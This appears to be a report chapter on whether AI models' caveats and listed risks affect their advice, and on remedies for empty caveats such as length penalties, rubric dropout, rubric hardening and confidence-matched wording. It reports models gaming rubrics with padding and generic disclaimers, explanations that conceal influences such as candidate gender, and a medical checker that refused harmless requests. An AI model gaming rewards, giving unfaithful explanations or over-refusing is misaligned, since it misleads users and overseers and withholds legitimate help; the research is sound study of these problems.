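These experiments do not directly test the caveats readers see. Most listed alternatives and risks appear in the final answer, often after the recommendation. A model writes in order, so a list that follows "Sign contract A" can't have caused that recommendation. The same risks may still have influenced the model earlier, in its trace or internal computation. Changing the facts in the prompt can settle whether they did, but cutting or editing the final answer can't.

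*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) changes details of a question to test whether a model's explanation cites what influenced its answer. When GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time, and its explanations cited the candidates' skills, traits and ages. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the new female candidate 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender in either version.

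To measure the influence of a consideration *C*, Matton and colleagues use a language model to change *C* in the question, then compare the answers:

$$\text{effect}(C) = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_v)\,\|\,P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the original question, $x_v$ is the question with *C* changed to *v*, *V* is the set of alternative values and *Y* is the model's answer. The KL divergence is zero if the change doesn't affect how often the model gives each answer, and it grows as those frequencies diverge. The researchers also record how often the explanations cite *C* as an influence. Explanations are *faithful* to the extent that how often they cite each consideration correlates with the size of its effect. On medical questions, the researchers found cases where the explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

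*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sorts considerations by whether they change the decision and whether the explanation mentions them.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the decision | A disclosed reason | A hidden reason |
| Does not change the decision | An idle item | Rightly left out |

Gender in the nursing example is a hidden reason, while a listed risk that had no influence on the recommendation is an idle item. Some evaluations check only whether explanations mention the considerations that changed the decision, and a model could pass those by mentioning everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examines the conflict between concise and comprehensive explanations, including how far models could game the measures. The researchers tested 75 models and found that larger and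 more capable models were consistently more faithful.

An explanation can be informative overall even if some of the considerations it lists did not affect the answer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a model would answer when a question changed. Seeing that model's explanation of its original answer corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best-performing models.

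### A test for listed risks

The same method could test whether the risks a model lists affect its advice. A researcher would collect those risks, write versions of the prompt in which one risk is much more or much less likely, and sample many recommendations for each version. If the model recommends contract A in 96 of 100 answers when the supplier has a 10 per cent chance of failing, but in 30 of 100 when the chance is 50 per cent, the risk affects the recommendation.

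An unchanged recommendation is harder to interpret, because the model may have weighed the risk and rightly found that other considerations outweighed it. The payoffs in the workshop example help to distinguish this case from one in which the model ignored the risk.

| Change to the prompt | Better contract | If the model still recommends A |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of supplier failure rises from 10% to 20% | A (88, compared with 80 for B) | It may have weighed the risk or ignored it |
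| The chance rises from 10% to 50% | B (80, compared with 70 for A) | It did not give the risk enough weight |
| A rent rise becomes certain | A | It is right, and the rent has no bearing on the choice |

A useful test of whether a listed risk affects a model's recommendation has to change the risk enough that a different choice becomes best. The size of that change is easy to find when the payoffs are known, but in most real advice they aren't. Researchers could instead ask the model what would reverse its recommendation, make that change and see whether the recommendation reverses. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies the same standard to models' explanations, treating a proposed change as faithful only if it alters the model's answer.

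No published study seems to have run the whole test on risks that models chose to list. The nearest result for final advice comes from *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), which changed only a household's answer to a question about risk tolerance. The share of money that models recommended putting into stocks changed by an average of 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt changed it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so the models evidently used the household's answer.

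The models responded strongly to risk tolerance, but this may have been an overreaction. They changed the recommended stock share by 19.5 to 28.5 points for each level of risk tolerance, while the stock holdings of otherwise similar real households differed by 10.4 points per level. Real households are a weak standard, though, because they can be slow to adjust their investments.

The test also needs a control for wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) described the same odds as gains or as losses. The type of recommendation changed in 34.2 per cent of cases, compared with 7.1 per cent when the researchers repeated the same wording. Most of these changes were in whether the model committed to a recommendation at all. Putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the rate to 6.7 per cent. Without this control, a researcher who replaced "the supplier is reliable" with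 "the supplier could collapse" might measure the effect of the alarming word "collapse". *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also found that the measured benefit of explanations depends on how researchers construct the altered questions.

Risks that the model introduced itself are harder to test because the original prompt doesn't mention them. Adding one to the prompt draws attention to it as well as changing its likelihood. The test should therefore compare two prompts that both mention the risk, one giving it a low probability and the other a high one.

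Even a well-controlled test measures only what influenced the model. For an item such as the workshop's broken saw, researchers would have to record whether it changed the model's advice on what to check or prepare, as well as whether it changed the recommended contract. They would also have to judge separately whether the reader could use each item, since a model can list a useful risk that did not affect its choice.

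## Which remedies cut empty caveats, and what do they cost?

Developers can try to cut empty caveats by penalizing length, changing the grading criteria, banning hedges or matching a model's wording to its confidence. Some of these remedies raise test scores, but none of the studies described here counted empty caveats, so the effect on them can only be inferred. Most of the remedies can also remove useful warnings, because they target an answer's length, wording or average reward rather than whether a sentence could change what the reader does.

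### Charging for length

HealthBench Professional is an extension of HealthBench with 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations, each with its own rubric. As Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA*, OpenAI adjusts its scores for length:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(L - 2000)$$

*s* is the rubric score, from 0 to 1, and *L* is the length of the answer in characters. A 4,400-character answer loses about 0.07, or 7 points out of 100. Some developers apply a correction nearly three times as steep to the hardest part of the original HealthBench.

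Cruz and Rey-Blanco built a medical assistant in which seven connected AI components research a question, reason about it, write an answer and check it. Its answers averaged 4,383 characters. The researchers then set a limit of 3,000 characters and instructed the writing and checking components to cut introductions and transitional filler but keep doses, time limits, warning signs and possible diagnoses. The average length fell by 36 per cent, to 2,789 characters, and the adjusted score rose from 0.617 to 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

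Shortening the answers raised the score by 0.011, but only because it reduced the average penalty by about 0.047. Without the penalty, the score would have fallen by roughly 0.036, from about 0.687 to 0.650. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the reported score fell from 0.677 to 0.659. Each score has a standard error of about 0.02, so the loss is not certain. The shorter answers probably left out a little of the content that earns rubric points, though a busy clinician might still prefer them.

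A length penalty also does little about caveats that a rubric rewards. "Any contract carries some legal risk." is 37 characters long, so it lowers an answer's score by 0.001. If one of a rubric's ten equal criteria asks for a comment on legal risk, the same sentence adds 0.1. A penalty steep enough to cancel that gain would remove the entire score of a 2,400-character answer. The reminder to check that the second saw will be back from repair lowers the score by 0.002, and it adds nothing if the rubric doesn't mention the saw. The penalty therefore discourages whatever the rubric doesn't reward, even if the reader needs it.

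Cruz and Rey-Blanco similarly warn that the penalty can fall on references, caveats and contraindications that apply to a particular patient, and they suggest that clinicians check how quality varies with length. In their results, answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters scored highest (0.71 on average) and those under 2,000 scored lowest (0.47), although the shortest answers may have been to harder questions.

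Limiting length during training has not worked much better. In the experiments described earlier, halving the length limit barely helped, and Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty made a model overconfident.

### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* addresses tricks that earn the same reward at every training step, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary. At each step, the method hides a random share of each rubric's criteria and scores the answers on the rest:

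$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

$w_k$ is the weight of criterion *k*, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is in use at that step and 0 if it is hidden. All sixteen answers to a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The judge grades the full rubric anyway, so the method requires no extra judging.

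The researchers trained models on RubricHub's medical or science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini grading the answers. To measure quality independently of the reward, they tested the models on the hardest HealthBench questions or on ResearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded the test answers every 20 steps. The first three columns of scores are averages over steps 400 to 600, and the last is the highest score the model without dropout reached at any step.

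| Model and subject | Nothing hidden | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Peak with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

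Dropout slowed the decline in quality but did not stop it. In every row, a developer would have done better by training without dropout and stopping at the peak. Finding the peak requires regular checks with an expensive judge, so dropout is useful mainly to developers who can't afford those checks. Even stopping at the peak may not be enough, because most of the damage in the experiment that measured appropriateness came within the first 50 steps.

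The gains in medicine are also uncertain because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. When they repeated the run for the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria hidden, its score fell from 26.2 to 23.1, which is no better than the 23.2 it scored with nothing hidden. The largest gains in science are less likely to be noise.

Dropout may do little about caveats in particular. If every criterion is equally likely to be hidden, each one's average contribution to the difference between two answers' scores shrinks by the same proportion, and the training algorithm then rescales the rewards. A disclaimer therefore earns as much reward relative to a correct recommendation as before. Dropout does add noise, especially for an answer whose lead depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks,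 but they call the explanation an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The workshop rubric with ten equal criteria shows the limits of hiding criteria at random. The short answer met the five criteria about the choice, and the long answer met everything except the recommendation. Hiding five criteria can leave 252 different sets. The short answer wins on one of them, ties on 20 and loses on 231. Hiding criteria also doesn't stop training from rewarding a generic disclaimer, because the method draws a separate set for each prompt. With half the criteria hidden, advice to consult a professional would still earn credit on about half of the prompts whose rubrics include it.

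The test answers are somewhat more encouraging. Late in training, the science answers from the model without dropout were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them ran to the length limit. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model met 52.4 per cent of the ResearchQA criteria about limitations, compared with 64.8 per cent when dropout hid half the criteria. In that run, dropout seems to have preserved limitations that were needed to answer the question, but the 4-billion-parameter model showed no such gain.

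Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, so when one version is hidden, the others still apply. A variant of the method therefore hides similar criteria together. If three criteria all require a referral and each has an even chance of being hidden, hiding them separately removes the incentive one time in eight, while hiding them as a group removes it half the time. This variant scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout.

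The method can hide an essential criterion, such as telling a patient to call for emergency help. The researchers suggest exempting such criteria but have not tested this. Hiding 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than hiding none (27.7 compared with 28.2), probably because too little of the rubric remained.

### Attacking a rubric before training

RubricArmor changes what the criteria require. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models to find and repair the weaknesses in a rubric before any training begins:

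1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A verifier checks that the answer earns full marks, and a separate judge checks that the defect is real and substantially reduces the answer's quality.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that the defective answer loses credit.
4. A reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed the city in Asia. The original rubric covered only the name, so the answer got full marks until the repair added a check on the location.

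In the workshop example, an attacker could write "Sign contract A. The supplier could fail" to satisfy a rubric that requires a recommendation and a risk. A repaired criterion might require the probability of failure at which contract B would become the better choice. The check for shallow criteria has a similar aim, but RubricArmor also has to produce an answer that exploits the weakness. This extra step seems to matter, because accuracy at picking the better of two answers was 77.1 per cent with the full method, 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects, and 70.1 per cent with rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

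Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with the repaired rubrics and with rubrics from four other methods. To measure quality independently of the reward, they had GPT-4.1 grade the results on three general benchmarks without the training rubrics. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. The two exceptions were win rates for Qwen2.5-7B without correction for length or style. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, a rival method led by 39.99 per cent to 39.64, but RubricArmor led by 33.64 to 31.89 after correction for length.

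A corrected win rate is only a statistical estimate, and it doesn't show how many caveats the answers contained or whether readers could use them.

The repairs made the rubrics only slightly longer. On one set of questions, the average number of criteria rose from 4.36 to 4.66. This matters because each added criterion can become another item for the model to include. Repairing each rubric takes several rounds of model calls, but developers do this only once, before training.

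The method also depends on what the judge counts as a serious defect. If it treats a list of idle risks as thoroughness, it will reject an attack that exposes the padding, and the rubric will not change. Since LLM judges differ widely in how they treat filler, a developer would have to tell the judge to count it as a defect. RubricArmor also averages the criteria, so a response can still make up for a missed decision by scoring well on easy items, which conjunctive grouping and failure clauses prevent.

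### Banning hedges and long lists

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its open-weight model Kimi K2 with rules that discourage padding. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judged its own answers to open-ended tasks by comparing them in pairs against several sets of rules. One rule favours answers without unnecessary detail, discourages long lists unless the task requires them, and calls for a single, well-defined answer when the user expects a choice. Other rules forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good.

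The report's discussion of limitations also says that the rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging language, such as "this may not be accurate" and "I might be wrong", although the list of rules itself does not include this prohibition. The report explains that such phrases can reflect real humility but are often penalized as uninformative or performative.

The developers warn that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty, because the rules may favour answers that seem confident even when the question is ambiguous, and may discourage suitably cautious answers or ones that give several perspectives. They suggest that future rules treat calibrated uncertainty more carefully, but give no figures for how many empty caveats the rules removed or how much overconfidence they caused.

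The rule discouraging long lists could remove the remarks about rent and demand from the workshop answer, but the rule banning "I might be wrong" would leave them in, because neither expresses doubt about the recommendation. The ban would remove a phrase that most LLM judges already penalise, and it could also remove justified doubt. Kimi K2 answered 31 per cent of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a deliberately difficult test of short factual answers, so a reader would often benefit from a warning on questions like these.

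### When models must hedge or avoid lists

Requiring hedges can also make answers less comprehensive. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave 40 requests for explanations, advice, comparisons and technical detail to two small models from 2024, with and without an instruction to avoid definitive claims and use words such as "may", "might" and "could". GPT-4o compared the two answers to each request side by side and rated how comprehensive each was. With the hedging instruction, the ratings fell by 26.4 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

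Any constraint on the model's wording seems to cause much of this loss. The table shows how the ratings changed under several instructions.

| Instruction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Use a professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Do not use lists | −16.8% | −18.4% |
| Do not open with a phrase such as "Certainly!" | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Use hedging language | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Do not use commas | −31.0% | −71.0% |

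The 26 per cent loss from hedging therefore doesn't show how much less useful hedges make an answer, or how much removing them would improve an ordinary one. Part of the loss could also come from the judge, GPT-4o. In the earlier tests of uncertainty markers, it rejected correct answers more often when they were hedged, and here it may have marked down the cautious wording as well as any missing content.

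The researchers showed that the models could satisfy the constraints on commas and the word "the" without shortening their answers so much. When a model wrote a normal answer first and then rewrote it under the constraint, Llama kept 96 per cent of the original length, compared with 49 per cent when it had to obey the constraint from the start. Qwen kept 59 per cent, compared with 13 per cent. The researchers did not try this with hedging, but the results suggest that a developer who needs cautious wording should have the model write the answer first and qualify it afterwards. The developer would also need some control over the rewriting step, since GPT-6 Astra added redundant qualifications when it revised finished paragraphs for peer review.

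Banning bullet points to cut padding may also remove useful content. In a separate test of eight prompts, three models' answers without lists were 89 per cent as long as their ordinary answers but kept only 58 per cent of the factual claims. The test did not check whether the new answers contained other claims instead, and a model trained to write without lists might lose less than one told to do so in a prompt.

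Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also found that scoring answers one at a time can understate how much a remedy reduces their quality. When a judge scored Llama's answers this way, eight constraints on punctuation, lists and common words reduced quality by an average of 3.5 per cent. When a judge using the same model compared each answer with the unconstrained one, the loss was 23.4 per cent. A short answer can read well on its own, and its omissions become obvious only next to a fuller one. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answers were constrained, confirmed that the constrained answers had lost real content. A developer who tests a ban on caveats by scoring the new answers separately could miss a similar loss.

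### Matching words to confidence

A developer could instead train or instruct a model to express doubt only where it has some. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call a model's wording *faithful* if it is as decisive as the model's internal confidence warrants. Their score for an answer is

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\,\mathrm{dec}(A_n) - \mathrm{conf}(A_n)\,\big|$$

$A_1$ to $A_N$ are the claims in the answer. An LLM judge rates how decisively the answer states each claim, from 0 to 1, and this rating is *dec*. To estimate *conf*, the researchers sample 20 more answers to the same question and check whether each one supports the claim. They score support as 1, contradiction as 0 and an unclear case as 0.5, and *conf* is the average score.

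Suppose an answer contains the claim "Contract A pays more" with a decisiveness of 1, and 19 of the 20 other answers agree while one contradicts it. The gap is 0.05. The answer also contains the claim "Your supplier will probably deliver" with a decisiveness of 0.7, but only half of the other answers support it, so the gap is 0.2. The average gap is 0.125, so the answer scores 0.875.

Both measurements are imperfect. The judge's decisiveness ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.67, which is useful but far from exact. Agreement between samples measures consistency, not accuracy, so a model that makes the same mistake 20 times counts as fully confident.

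The score for a whole dataset is the average across levels of confidence. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that states everything as certain scores 0.5. Without special instructions, the 16 models tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten sets of questions. Many answers expressed no uncertainty, even when the model was very unsure. With the best of several simple requests to express uncertainty, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

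The measure can reward empty caveats. On the same assumption, a model that worded every claim as equally likely to be true or false would score 0.75, higher than any of those averages, although readers couldn't use its hedges to decide which claims to doubt. Liu and colleagues also report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which hedging every claim equally can't raise. Across the datasets, this correlation was 0.19 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini.

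MetaFaith is a prompting method that leaves the model unchanged. One language model writes instructions for another to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer. The instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61 per cent, and human annotators preferred the resulting answers 83 per cent of the time. Developers can use the method with models whose internal workings they can't see. Checking the result still requires generating and comparing the 20 extra answers.

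The evidence on training is more limited. Liu and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an open model, after each of its three stages of training. With the most effective prompt asking it to express uncertainty, its average faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.53 and then 0.55. Without such a prompt, the scores were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. The later stages may have made the model a little better at following the prompt, but they did not make its ordinary answers more faithful.

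Calibrating a model's confidence to match how often it is right did not solve the problem either. The researchers combined a simple request for uncertainty with three established calibration methods. Two reduced faithfulness from between 0.5 and 0.6 to below 0.3. The third, which adjusts predicted probabilities with a single number, had mixed effects. Improving this kind of calibration can therefore make a model less faithful.

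Even a faithful hedge can be irrelevant to the decision. If a model is 30 per cent confident that the workshop's rent will rise, "Your rent might go up, though it probably won't" may match its confidence exactly, but the owner should sign contract A whether or not the rent rises. A faithful model would also use different words for a 70 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that the supplier will deliver, but contract A is the better choice in both cases, because B becomes better only when the chance falls below two thirds. Conversely, a model can state a decision-relevant caveat with complete confidence, such as "Choose B if you think the chance of failure is above one in three."

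A developer who wants to keep only the useful hedges has to estimate both how confident the model is and what is at stake for the reader.

### Warnings that depend on the facts

One component of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's medical assistant decides whether to warn by checking the facts of the case. Before the system writes something that a patient or clinician will act on, such as a translated prescription or discharge instructions, it checks the drugs and the patient's condition against a short table of dangerous combinations, such as a common blood-pressure drug during pregnancy. If it finds a match, it either refuses to write the document or adds a specific warning. For example, it would warn against giving loperamide, a treatment for diarrhoea, to a patient with a fever, because the fever may come from an infection that the drug can make worse.

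This nearly matches the definition of a decision-relevant caveat, because the warning appears when it gives someone a reason not to use the drug. The researchers credit the check with a gain of 2.2 points on the full benchmark and 5 points on questions designed to provoke unsafe answers. The 2.2-point gain is about the size of the standard error, so the evidence for it is modest.

In a 50-case trial that applied the check to every kind of task, the score fell by 13.8 points. The system began refusing harmless requests that mentioned a drug, including some for educational material and for help in answering misinformation. Trials of this size are unreliable. Another change raised the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 on all 525. Still, the refusals show why the check needs a narrow scope.

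The researchers also tried a more capable model as the final checker, but they report that this did not help, because the model hedged where the rubric required an explicit recommendation. The table of drug combinations avoids that problem by leaving less to the model's judgement, but it covers only the dangers that someone thought to include.
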